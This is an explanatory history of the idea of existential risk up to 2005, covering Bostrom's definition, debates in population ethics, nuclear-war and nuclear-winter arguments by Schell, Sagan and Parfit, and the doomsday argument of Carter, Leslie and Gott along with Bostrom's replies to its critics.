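# The concept of existential risk before 2005: its early intellectual history

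## What existential risk means and how the idea took shape by 2005

An existential risk threatens the whole future of humanity as well as the people alive when it strikes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) applied it to any risk whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Human extinction qualifies, and so does an outcome in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they or their descendants might have become.

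For Bostrom, whether a catastrophe was existential depended on whether the damage was permanent, not on the number of dead. He counted a world government with surveillance good enough to defeat every future uprising as a possible existential catastrophe, even if its subjects were numerous and well fed, because it could oppress humanity permanently. He cited Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* as the familiar picture of such a regime. He excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons, though it could kill far more people than that government, because humanity could eventually recover. He excluded a "Nazi-style Reich" that collapsed after ten years for the same reason, while calling both prospects extremely horrible.

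Some later writers have defined the term more narrowly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on such dangers, has defined an existential risk as one that could eliminate humanity or kill so many people that the survivors could not rebuild present living standards. *Timeline of existential risk*, an online chronology, uses the same wording. This definition would exclude Huxley's comfortable, stagnant society.

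### Probability and value

Bostrom treated the probability of a disaster as subjective, meaning the degree of confidence that the best available evidence supports. His example was the first atomic test. Some of the bomb's builders had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and burn the planet. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but Bostrom considered the test the first human-made existential risk because nobody could be certain beforehand. He also counted all-out nuclear war as an existential risk as long as we cannot be sure that humanity would survive it. A subjective reading is hard to avoid in this field because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency.

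To compare one risk with another, a planner also needs to know how much each would cost. The usual tool is expected value. One multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + ... + pₙvₙ

A one-in-ten chance of losing a thousand lives has an expected loss of 100 lives, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million has an expected loss of 1,000. By this measure, the less likely disaster deserves more effort. Bostrom reasoned similarly when he wrote that existential risk would deserve very serious attention even if its probability were only about 1 percent.

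How much would be lost if humanity went extinct depends on whether people who will never exist count morally. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome contains the greatest sum of well-being. If each life is given a score for well-being, ten billion people at 10 total 100 billion and twenty billion people at 6 total 120 billion, so the larger population is the better outcome even though everyone in it is worse off. On this view, extra happy lives are gains, and extinction forfeits all those that would have followed. According to *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of research on existential risk, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick was the first to note what this implies about human extinction. He called it the greatest crime a utilitarian could conceive of.

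Person-affecting views deny the premise. On these views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and failing to create a person harms no one. In a slogan that Beard and Torres quote, the philosopher Jan Narveson said that utilitarians "are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

The two views differ most clearly in a peaceful case. Suppose everyone now alive freely decided to have no children and then lived a long and contented life. A total utilitarian would see an enormous loss. A defender of the person-affecting view would say that this is worse for nobody, unless some of the living came to regret it. Both would condemn a war that killed everyone, but they would disagree about whether the loss of future generations made it worse.

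### Human potential and the evidence of survival

The meaning of "potential" in Bostrom's definition depends on some idea of what humanity could become, and his was transhumanist. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human biological limits. In the *Transhumanist FAQ*, published by the movement's main association, Bostrom (2003) listed eliminating ageing and enhancing intellectual, physical and psychological capacities among transhumanism's aims. His formal definition of transhumanism also included studying the dangers of these technologies, and he wrote that some of them could threaten the survival of the species.

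A posthuman, in the same vocabulary, is a being with far greater capacities and a far longer life than present humans. It might be an artificial intelligence, an upload (a human mind transferred from a brain to a computer), or a biological person after many small enhancements that add up to a large one. The term does not imply that ordinary humans have died out.

These notions affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom classed a permanent failure to reach the posthuman stage as an existential disaster, even if human life went on. Someone who thinks the human condition is already good enough could disagree that such a future would be a disaster.

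The last basic notion, anthropic reasoning, means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer at a particular place and time. Bostrom used it in 2002 to warn against taking comfort from the survival of life on Earth for billions of years. Suppose that on 999 of every 1,000 planets like Earth, some disaster kills everything before intelligence evolves. Observers would arise only on the remaining planet, and they would look back on an unbroken record of survival much like ours. They could not tell from that record alone whether their planet was safe or lucky. Other philosophers had by then applied the same style of reasoning to the future in the doomsday argument, which holds that our early place in the order of human births makes extinction in the near future more probable than we thought.

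### Chronology, 1945 to 2005

Novelists and scientists had imagined the end of humanity long before 1945. The atomic bomb added a cause that governments could set off. Much of the writing that then shaped the concept of existential risk appeared in two periods, the early to mid-1980s and the years around 2000.

- 1945: The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.
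- 1955: Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race.
- 1982: The American journalist Jonathan Schell published *The Fate of the Earth*, on nuclear war and extinction, in *The New Yorker*.
- 1983: The astronomer Carl Sagan warned that smoke from a nuclear war could darken and chill the Earth, and perhaps extinguish the species.
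- 1984: The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit published *Reasons and Persons*, which dealt with population ethics and duties to future generations.
- 1986: The engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of structures atom by atom.
- 1996: The philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World*, a book on the science and ethics of human extinction that defended the doomsday argument.
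- 1998: Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association.
- 2000: The computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in *Wired* that researchers give up the pursuit of some dangerous kinds of knowledge.
- 2002: Bostrom's "Existential Risks" appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March.
- 2003: The cosmologist Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century*, put civilization's chance of surviving the next hundred years at about one half.
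- 2003: Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", in the journal *Utilitas*, estimated how many lives the settlement of space could support.
- 2004: The American judge Richard Posner published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, on law, economics and extreme risks.
- 2005: Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University.

### Bostrom's career to 2005

Bostrom was born in Sweden in 1973 and studied for his doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics from 1996 to 2000, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. In February 1998, while still a student there, he told a mailing list in *Announcement* (Bostrom, 1998) that the new World Transhumanist Association would aim to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline". He lectured at Yale from 2000 to 2002, held a British Academy fellowship at Oxford from 2003 to 2005, and then became the founding director of the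 Future of Humanity Institute. The copy of *Existential Risks* (2002) on his website gives his affiliation as Oxford, but Oxford's repository entry for the article includes a note that he was at Yale when it came out.

Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how Bostrom learned from a fellow philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that James Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom put his case to the university's development office, and a small part of Martin's gift of more than £70 million paid for the institute, which the university initially set up for three years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, called it surprising that the institute ever started, because academic funders prefer topics with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and the institute's topic had none of these.

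### Four positions and a dispute about origins

The works in the chronology belong to four positions, which differ in what they set out to explain. Writers on nuclear war, most importantly Schell, Sagan and Parfit, argued that the end of humanity would be worse than the deaths of nearly everyone because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. Leslie and others used anthropic reasoning to estimate how long humanity is likely to last. Transhumanists hoped that new technologies would help people overcome their biological limits, but came to fear that the same technologies could kill everyone. Scientists and lawyers, including Rees and Posner, examined particular hazards and asked how societies should assess and control them.

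The people involved were more connected than their positions were. Leslie argued about ethics as well as probability, and Bostrom worked on anthropic reasoning while he was organizing transhumanists. In the acknowledgments of the 2002 article, Bostrom thanked Leslie for comments, and Joy and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer for discussions. He had presented an earlier version in Palo Alto in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded to prepare the world for nanotechnology.

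Historians disagree about whether transhumanists originated the concept or named and broadened a concern that philosophers and scientists already had. Beard and Torres date existential risk studies, as a unified field, from Bostrom's 2002 article and trace its motives to total utilitarianism and transhumanism. They credit Leslie and Rees with helping to lay its foundations, and they treat the novelists and worried scientists of the Cold War as its prehistory. This dispute leads to another, about whether a transhumanist origin, if the concept had one, is a reason to think differently of it now.

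Several people who have written this history have a stake in it. SJ Beard is a researcher in the field, and Émile Torres, who once contributed to it, has become one of its best-known critics. Anders Sandberg worked at the institute whose history he wrote. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) recounted the growth of a movement he had helped organize, and described the association he co-founded as an attempt at a "more mature and academically respectable form of transhumanism".

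## The nuclear-age argument that extinction is worse than mass death

The most influential writers on nuclear war regarded the loss of future generations as separate from the deaths in such a war and as a much greater loss, an idea that predates the atomic bomb.

### A loss separate from the deaths

Sidgwick's remark about the greatest conceivable crime comes from a discussion of celibacy. In *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), he found nothing plainly wrong with one person's decision to have no children; the crime was a universal refusal to have them. Nobody in this example dies early, so any crime must lie in the absence of the people who would have come afterwards. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that anyone who reasons like Sidgwick has to judge extinction first by how humanity dies out and then by what the world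 lacks afterwards.

In their 1955 manifesto, Russell, Einstein and the other signatories warned that "a war with H-bombs might possibly put an end to the human race". They were thinking of radioactive fallout, and expected a minority of people to die suddenly and the majority to die slowly of disease. One signatory, the geneticist Hermann Muller, had discovered that radiation causes mutations. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) traces the Pugwash conferences to this appeal. From 1957 these meetings opened communication across the Cold War divide and prepared the ground for the test ban treaty of 1963 and the non-proliferation treaty of 1968.

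The signatories also mentioned the progress in happiness, knowledge and wisdom that humanity could still choose. They did not ask whether losing that progress would be a wrong in addition to the killing.

In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) separated the deaths of living people from the loss of future generations by imagining two catastrophes. In the first, a nuclear war kills most people, but a few million survive on a habitable planet and their descendants perhaps restore the old numbers. In the second, a substance released into the environment sterilizes everybody but does no other harm, so nobody dies early but the population gradually falls to zero. Extinction by nuclear war would combine both losses. Schell feared that readers, overwhelmed by the thought of billions of deaths, would never notice the loss of future generations, which he called the "second death", the death of mankind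 itself.

He argued from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of a common world, with little appeal to sums of happiness. This world consists of the institutions, arts and sciences that outlast each person and need new generations to carry them on. He also denied that anyone could measure the worth of humanity as a whole, because people apply standards of usefulness, justice and beauty to things within human life, and without people nobody could apply them.

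Schell concluded that each generation has an obligation to survive so that later ones can be born. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers had argued in 1958 that people might have to risk all human life for the sake of a free life worth living. Schell replied that a person can die for others, but humanity includes everyone, so its death could serve nobody. He called such a sacrifice aggression by a few against all, because in practice one or two countries would make it on behalf of everyone else and the unborn without consulting them.

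He did not think the duty justified every means of fulfilling it. He wrote that during the détente of the 1970s both superpowers had begun to excuse repression as necessary for peace, and he worried about what governments might justify by claiming to defend human survival.

### How to weigh an uncertain extinction

Schell thought a nuclear war might end the species, but he did not claim that it certainly would. He thought it exceedingly unlikely that blast and radiation would kill every person directly, and worried more about damage to the biosphere, above all to the ozone layer. In a 1975 report, the National Academy of Sciences had estimated that 10,000 megatons of explosions would reduce ozone by 30 to 70 percent in the Northern Hemisphere and by 20 to 40 percent in the Southern. Nobody knew how plants, insects and oceans would respond, and an experiment to find out would have required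 another Earth.

He went through the ways in which humanity might escape. The war might never happen, or the two sides might hold back some of their weapons, or the global effects might prove moderate. Even if they were extreme, the biosphere might withstand them. Schell allowed that these were substantial reasons for thinking extinction unlikely. He then argued that they should not change what we do. The chance of extinction may be only a fraction, but the stake is infinite, and a fraction of infinity is still infinity:

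p × ∞ = ∞, for any probability p above zero

He therefore argued that a possible extinction was morally the same as a certain one, and that governments had to treat nuclear weapons as if their use would definitely end the species.

If we take the argument literally, it implies that every risk of extinction is equally bad. A 1 percent risk and a 50 percent risk have the same infinite expected loss, so a treaty that cut the risk from 50 percent to 1 percent would achieve nothing by this measure. A government also couldn't choose between two policies that each carried some small chance of extinction. Schell called his infinity an analogy, and it may be harmless as a way of saying that we should never gamble with the species, but it doesn't help someone who has to compare dangers.

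The problem disappears if the stake is very large but finite. If extinction would be a loss of L, then cutting its probability from p to q is worth (p − q) × L, so a bigger cut is worth more. Sagan (1983) gave a figure for this loss in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*. He thought most of the victims of extinction would be the people who would never be born. Some people had left them out when they argued that the death of everyone on Earth was only about ten times as bad as a war that killed several hundred million.

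He assumed that the population would stay constant, that an average life would last about 100 years, and that humanity would survive for ten million years, which he took as typical of a successful species. His total implies a population of around five billion, slightly more than were then alive:

10,000,000 years ÷ 100 years per life = 100,000 lifetimes, one after another

100,000 lifetimes × 5 billion people = 500 trillion people

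Sagan concluded that the stakes were a million times greater for extinction than for the "more modest" nuclear wars, because he calculated that extinction would prevent 500 trillion lives, compared with the 500 million people such a war might kill.

His figures also show why it matters so much whether anyone survives. Suppose a war killed almost everybody and the survivors' descendants took 1,000 years to restore the population. With a population of five billion and lifetimes of 100 years, the loss would be at most 50 billion lives, one ten-thousandth of Sagan's total. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would be worse, with an expected loss of 500 billion lives.

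The figure depends heavily on the assumption that humanity would otherwise last ten million years. If it would last only one million, the total falls to 50 trillion and the ratio to 100,000, which is still large enough to support the argument. Estimates from 2002 and 2003 that allowed for space settlement were far larger. A more serious difficulty is that the calculation counts a person who is never born the same as a person who is killed. Sagan did not defend this equal weighting. He offered the number to readers who wanted one, and also mentioned other measures of the loss, including culture and science, the planet's evolutionary history, and the significance of our ancestors' lives.

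### Whether extinction is worse for anyone

Parfit gave the position its best-known form a year later, in *Reasons and Persons*. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences was greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99 percent war. With about 4.8 billion people alive in 1984, that war would kill about 4.75 billion, and killing everyone would add only 48 million deaths.

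Parfit believed that the difference between a nuclear war that killed 99 percent of people and one that killed everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and the war that killed 99 percent. Civilization was only a few thousand years old, and the Earth would remain habitable for at least another billion, so nearly all of civilization's history might still lie ahead. The surviving 1 percent could continue that history. Parfit thought that two kinds of people should agree with him. Utilitarians like Sidgwick would count the lost happiness of everyone who might have lived later. People who care less about total happiness would regret that science and art were left unfinished and that progress towards a just world had ended.

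The comparison assumes that humanity would recover from the 99 percent war. If the 48 million survivors died out within a few generations or could never rebuild, that war would also eliminate most of humanity's future and would be almost as bad as extinction.

Narveson's reply is more fundamental, because it denies that the missing future is a loss at all. He held that we should make people happy but have no reason to create happy people, and he accepted that humanity therefore has no duty to perpetuate itself. He would have to judge Parfit's outcomes by what happens to those who exist, which makes the first step, with its 4.75 billion deaths, about 99 times as bad as the second.

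Torres illustrates the disagreement with a graph that plots the badness of a catastrophe against the number of deaths. On both kinds of view, the line rises as more people die. On what Torres calls equivalence views, such as Narveson's, it stops rising when the last person dies, while on further-loss views, such as Parfit's, it jumps at that point. Torres accepts an equivalence view.

Schell had seen the difficulty. He asked who would miss human life if we extinguished it, answered "Nobody", and admitted that without a loser there can be no loss. He first looked for the harm among the living, whose marriages, art and politics lose their point if nothing is to follow them. But he did not want to value future people merely as an audience for our own projects. He argued that people who are never born cannot mourn the fact, but people who are born can be glad of it. He concluded that we should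 ask what survival would mean for the people who get to live, and want them to be born for their own sakes.

Narveson can grant that future people will be glad to exist and still reply that we would have wronged none of them by not creating them. Their gladness gives us a reason to create them only if we already believe that possible people have a claim on us, or that more happy lives make the world better. Schell asserted something like this but did not prove it.

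Parfit's book contains a stronger reply, known as the non-identity problem. Suppose a country can either conserve its resources or use them up. The choice will affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two centuries the country's population will consist of entirely different people under each policy. If the country uses up its resources, these later people will be poorer, though their lives will still be worth living. They cannot say the policy harmed them, because under the other policy they would not have existed. Yet most of us think using up the resources was the worse choice. If so, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, and the simplest defence of Narveson's view fails.

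The non-identity problem removes the simplest reason for dismissing future generations, but it does not show that Sagan was right to count people who would never be born among the losses from extinction. Someone can accept that it is better for whoever exists in the future to be well off and still deny that it is better for more people to exist. Total utilitarianism holds that a larger population can be better even if its members are worse off. Taken far enough, this implies that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion and never found a theory that avoided all such difficulties. How much worse extinction is than a war that kills 99 percent of people remains disputed.

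The German-American philosopher Hans Jonas reached a similar prohibition without adding up lives. He held that human beings are the only known creatures that can take responsibility for their actions. If they disappeared, morality would no longer have any known place in the physical world. From this he derived a duty to act so that the effects of one's action are "not destructive of the future possibility of such life", meaning genuinely human life. This duty requires that humanity exist, whatever its size. A stable population of ten million would satisfy it as well as one of five billion, but by Sagan's arithmetic the smaller population would mean hundreds of trillions fewer people.

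Jonas's duty also avoids Narveson's objection, because it does not rest on the interests of possible people. But his premise offers little to persuade someone who doubts that the universe would be worse without moral agents, given that nobody would be left to be wronged.

### What nuclear winter research claimed

None of these arguments shows that a nuclear war could kill everyone. When Schell wrote, the strongest evidence concerned ozone. He cited estimates that smoke and dust would cool the Earth by only about one degree Fahrenheit, and he warned that scientists might make further surprising discoveries. Within two years, Sagan and four colleagues predicted that temperatures would fall by tens of degrees Celsius.

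Their study, known as TTAPS from its authors' initials, examined several dozen possible wars. Black smoke from burning cities would absorb sunlight high in the atmosphere, leaving the ground below cold and dark. In the baseline case of 5,000 megatons, daylight across the Northern Hemisphere fell to a few percent of normal. An attack of only 100 megatons also had severe effects if it hit the centres of 100 cities. Sagan compared these predictions with the eruption of the Tambora volcano in 1815, which had cooled the world by only 1°C and still caused hard freezes the following year. He put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads and urged the superpowers, which then had close to 50,000 nuclear weapons between them, to reduce their arsenals below it.

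The scientists were more guarded about extinction. Forty biologists who met in April 1983 to assess the results thought that there might eventually be no human survivors in the Northern Hemisphere, but they said only that the extinction of the whole species "cannot be excluded". Sagan acknowledged that the prediction could be tested at most once, and that the climate model was one-dimensional, meaning it followed smoke up and down but not across the globe. He thought a fuller treatment of the winds might reduce the predicted cooling from 40°C to 30°C. He also listed effects that could make matters worse, such as smoke staying aloft for longer than the model assumed.

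The public campaign began on 30 October 1983, on the eve of a scientific conference in Washington, with an article by Sagan in the Sunday supplement *Parade*. The campaign soon met hostility. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a sceptical magazine article, called him a "prophet of doom" and complained that believers in nuclear winter were using it to promote a nuclear freeze and unilateral disarmament. Sagan did openly draw political conclusions from the research, which is a reason to check the physics carefully but does not show that it was wrong.

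In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues, including a member of the original TTAPS team, estimated in *Nature Food* that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. In 2025 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the chain of events from burning cities to failing harvests and the response of societies, and found serious gaps in knowledge at every stage. A famine on the scale Xia's team estimated would leave many survivors, so it would be closer to Parfit's second outcome than to his third. The value of the future would again depend on whether the survivors could recover.

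### Ruin without extinction

The nuclear writers had an argument about extinction but no general category covering every way of losing the future. Most of them considered only nuclear war. Schell went furthest beyond it, describing the nuclear danger as the highest peak of a wider ecological crisis and naming global warming from carbon dioxide as another peril of the same kind. The philosopher John Somerville founded a group in 1983 to prevent what he called nuclear omnicide, and according to Beard and Torres its aims extended to other threats to global existence.

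Beard and Bronson credit the science writer and novelist Isaac Asimov with the first non-fiction book to classify the whole range of possible catastrophes, *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979). Asimov arranged them in five classes, from the end of the universe down to a collapse of civilization that leaves human survivors. But Sagan and Parfit used only nuclear war to make their case about lost generations, and philosophers had no long treatment of many causes together with the ethics of extinction until Leslie's 1996 book.

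Their argument also barely addressed futures in which people survive but lose what made survival worthwhile. By Sagan's count, no lives would be lost under a tyranny that kept five billion people alive for ten million years. Parfit's concern for science, art and justice gave him grounds to condemn such a future, but his three outcomes differed only in how many people a war killed. Schell did consider that efforts to prevent extinction might lead to tyranny. He thought tyranny was by far the lesser evil, because any political system can change and extinction is forever. His own remedy, as the sociologist Dennis Wrong (1983) summarized it in a review, was to abolish sovereign states and set up a world government. Schell assumed that no government could make itself permanent. Twenty years later, Bostrom's example of an existential catastrophe without extinction was a world government that made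 itself permanent.

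## The doomsday argument and Bostrom's assessment of it

Schell, Sagan and Parfit were mainly concerned with how bad human extinction would be. To judge how likely it was, people had to study the dangers one by one. The doomsday argument is an attempt to infer something about that likelihood from how many people were born before us. If humanity were going to last millions of years and spread through the galaxy, we would be among the very first humans, whereas our place in the sequence would be fairly ordinary if humanity were going to end soon. Defenders of the argument conclude that an early end, whatever its cause, is more likely than the dangers alone would suggest.

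### Carter, Leslie and Gott

The Cambridge cosmologist Brandon Carter stated what he called the anthropic principle in the early 1970s. According to the principle, observers can only find themselves where observers can exist, so even if nearly all of the universe were hostile to life, we would still see a part that was not. In the early 1980s Carter noticed that related reasoning applies to our place in human history. He presented the idea in lectures but did not publish it. Leslie (1996) wrote in *The end is nigh*, an article for *Times Higher Education*, that Carter had "kept fairly quiet" about his discovery.

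Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, had heard rumours of Carter's argument from the physicist Frank Tipler. He published the argument in 1989 in the bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society and developed it in philosophy journals over the next few years. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, developed his own version without knowing of Carter's and published it in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993). The physicist Holger Nielsen also had the idea. Gott cited a 1989 paper by Nielsen, but Bostrom dates Nielsen's version to 1981 and suspects that Tipler influenced it, so the order of discovery is slightly uncertain.

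### Leslie's version in numbers

The argument can be illustrated with two urns. One contains balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other contains balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You choose an urn by tossing a coin, draw a ball at random and find that it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was one in ten from the first urn and one in a million from the second. You should now be about 99.999 percent sure that you chose the ten-ball urn.

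Leslie treated a person's place in the order of human births like the number on the ball. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom illustrated this with two hypotheses, that 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever have lived. Suppose that after studying nuclear weapons, asteroids and other threats, you give the smaller total a probability of 5 percent and the larger one 95 percent. About 60 billion people had been born by the start of this century, so your birth rank is roughly 60 billion. If you are equally likely to have any rank, the probability of having this one is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second, which is a thousand times smaller.

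Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the evidence on that hypothesis, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Only the ratio of a thousand to one matters here:

probability of the smaller total = (0.05 × 1,000) ÷ (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) = 50 ÷ 50.95 ≈ 98 percent

The result depends on the starting probability. Someone who at first gave the smaller total one chance in a thousand would raise that to about 50 percent, and someone who gave it one in a million would raise that to about one in a thousand. Leslie therefore claimed only that the probability of an early end should rise, and that people could lower it again by reducing the dangers.

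A total of 200 billion births would not mean that the end was close either, because it would leave another 140 billion to come. In a world of 12 billion people who live for 80 years each, about 150 million are born every year, so the remaining births would take more than nine centuries.

The total number of humans ever born could also stay small without a disaster. Humanity might last for a very long time with a much smaller population. It might also turn into posthumans whom we should not count as humans here, and the argument would then make an early transition more probable. Bostrom therefore described the conclusion as a list of alternatives, of which extinction in the near future is only one. For him the transition to posthumans could be a success, while a long and populous tyranny would be an existential catastrophe. The doomsday argument makes such a tyranny less probable, because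 so many people would be born under it. So even if the argument is sound, it gives us only a probability about births, and we need a separate judgement about which futures would be disasters.

### Gott's rule

Gott began with a visit he made to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He saw no reason to think that he had arrived at a special moment in its history, so he assumed that his visit fell at random between its beginning and its end. There was then a 50 percent chance that he was in the middle half of its lifetime, in which case it would last for between a third of its age and three times its age longer, or about 2.7 to 24 more years. The Wall fell 20 years after his visit, within that range.

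For 95 percent confidence, the visit has to fall in the middle 95 percent of the lifetime. If only 2.5 percent of the lifetime has passed, the remaining 97.5 percent is 39 times as long as the past. If 97.5 percent has passed, the remainder is 1/39 of the past. Gott applied this to a human species about 200,000 years old:

shortest future = 200,000 ÷ 39 ≈ 5,100 years

longest future = 200,000 × 39 = 7.8 million years

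He noted that the resulting total, between about 0.2 and 8 million years, is in line with the lifetimes of other species, which average about two million years for mammals. He also put the probability that humans would colonize the galaxy at about one in a billion, because he expected that colonization would mean at least a billion times more people living in the future than had lived already.

Counting births suits humanity better than counting years, because the population has grown so much. Gott also applied his rule to births, estimating about 70 billion in the past and predicting between 1.8 billion and 2.7 trillion more. Bostrom assumed 60 billion past births and got between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more. At 150 million births a year, Bostrom's figures correspond to between ten and about 15,000 more years, a far more pessimistic range than the one Gott derived from the age of the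 species.

Leslie's and Gott's arguments are often mentioned together, but they use different evidence. Leslie estimated the risk of extinction from evidence about particular dangers, then used birth rank to revise the estimate. Gott calculated a range for humanity's future lifespan from its age alone. Bostrom imagined a member of a terrorist group applying Gott's rule to Stonehenge when the group's explosives for destroying it are already in the truck. Because the monument is nearly 4,000 years old, the rule would still give it a good chance of lasting for centuries. Gott would have to restrict the rule to cases where we know nothing else relevant, which would exclude human survival because we know a great deal that bears on it.

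Gott later replied that his rule did include a very vague starting probability, which gives equal weight to every tenfold range of lifetimes. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, found this implausible. Gott had suggested an upper limit with five million zeros, and if every tenfold range up to that limit is equally likely, the Berlin Wall had only about one chance in a million of lasting between one year and 100,000 years.

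A second fault is that Gott's method ignores the fact that long-lasting things are more likely than brief ones to exist when someone happens to look. Once Olum allowed for this, he could infer from an object's age only that its total lifetime must be at least that long. As a check, he used radioactive atoms, whose survival follows a known law, and Gott's method predicts the wrong lifetimes for them. Olum also examined two decades of Broadway shows, because Gott had claimed some success in predicting their runs. The rule worked fairly well for shows that had already run for a long time, since the distribution of long runs happened to make its two errors nearly cancel. For very new shows, its predictions of closure were much too confident. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, allowed that the proposal contained "a grain of truth" but denied that it had the universal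 power Gott attributed to it.

Gott's range for the human species therefore has little support. The more serious argument is Leslie's, which does take the dangers into account.

### Leslie's book

The doomsday argument was only one part of Leslie's *The end of the world* (1996). The book also surveyed everything scientists had suggested might cause human extinction, and argued that extinction would be a tragedy.

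Leslie's article of the same year covered a range of threats, including accidental nuclear war, biological weapons whose makers relied on a vaccine that failed, new diseases, comets and supernovae. He worried that damage to the ozone layer might kill the ocean's phytoplankton, on which the rest of life depends, and that warming might release methane and so cause more warming. He also considered whether physicists using an accelerator might make a lump of quark matter that converted everything it touched, or upset the state of empty space and start a bubble of destruction that spread at nearly the speed of light. He thought tiny self-copying machines might overrun the planet, but probably not for two or three centuries. He was more worried about computers in the near future. They already helped to control nuclear weapons, and some researchers who expected machines to overtake people in the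 coming century thought it might be good if machines replaced us entirely. Leslie doubted that computers would ever be conscious, and if they were not, their lives would be worth nothing to them.

He also counted bad philosophy among the dangers, meaning theories like Narveson's, on which people who never come into existence can't have lost anything. He wrote that such theories might threaten our survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers".

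Leslie's probability argument applied to any cause of extinction, which gave him a reason to consider all the causes together and seek one overall figure. In the book he estimated the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 30 percent. The Times Higher Education review *Apocalypse sooner or later* quotes him describing the chance of survival as "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". His article gives the figure as 40 percent and explains that he had been inclined to put the risk at about 5 percent, a guess based on the dangers themselves, until he took the doomsday argument into account.

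If Leslie started from the same 5 percent in the book, the argument raised his estimate much less than Bostrom's worked example would suggest. The odds of extinction rise about eightfold between 5 and 30 percent, compared with a thousandfold in the example. The two calculations concern different hypotheses, but Leslie also had a reason to be cautious, since he believed the argument was weaker if the future is not yet determined. In *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999), he still thought humans might well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries. No calculation produces his 30 percent, so it is best understood as a personal judgement informed by the argument.

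The philosopher Mark Greenberg called the doomsday argument a case of "probabilistic illusion" in *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, a review for the London Review of Books. Many readers agreed that it was an illusion but disagreed about where the mistake lay.

### Whether one person is a fair sample

In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom estimated that he had met more than a hundred objections, many of which contradicted each other. He had begun to sort them in *The doomsday argument is alive and kicking* (Bostrom, 1999), an article in *Mind* that he wrote as a doctoral student. It was a reply to Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, who had claimed in the same journal to refute the argument.

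Korb and Oliver imagined a population that dies out after exactly 1,000 people. Each person guesses that the total will be at most twice their own birth rank. The first 499 are wrong and the other 501 are right, which Korb and Oliver thought a miserable record for a method of prediction. Bostrom answered that they had chosen the boldest guess a believer would make at even odds, so they should have expected about 50 percent to be right. If people guess that the total is at most three times their rank, 667 are right, and if they guess thirty times, 967 are. Korb and Oliver pointed out in their *Comment on Nick Bostrom's 'the doomsday argument is alive and kicking'* (Korb and Oliver, 1999) that a larger population would make the advantage in their example as small as one liked. That is true of the twofold guess but not of the threefold and thirtyfold guesses.

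The same reasoning answers the objection that a Cro-Magnon who used the argument would have been wrong. If every human guesses that he or she is not in the first tenth of all humans, nine-tenths of them will be right, and the Cro-Magnon is among the tenth who are wrong.

Korb and Oliver also applied the argument to a person's own life. You are very early in the sequence of minutes between first hearing of the argument and your death, so you should apparently expect to die before you finish reading their article. Bostrom replied that healthy people have an extremely low probability of dying in the next half-hour, and even a large proportional increase leaves it low. We also know roughly how long other people live, and this cancels the increase.

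Korb and Oliver's most interesting objection concerned the starting probabilities. Instead of two possible totals for the number of humans who will ever live, they considered 2,048, from one billion to 2,048 billion, all equally likely. Extending the list raises the expected total without limit and so puts doomsday further off. Bostrom replied that nobody can make the world safer by considering a longer list. The method would have been no comfort during the Cuban missile crisis. Even in Korb and Oliver's own example, taking birth rank into account lowers the expected total from roughly a trillion people to 562 billion. Bostrom concluded that the starting probabilities have to come from an assessment of the actual threats to humanity, and he cited "Existential Risks" in a footnote for his own assessment.

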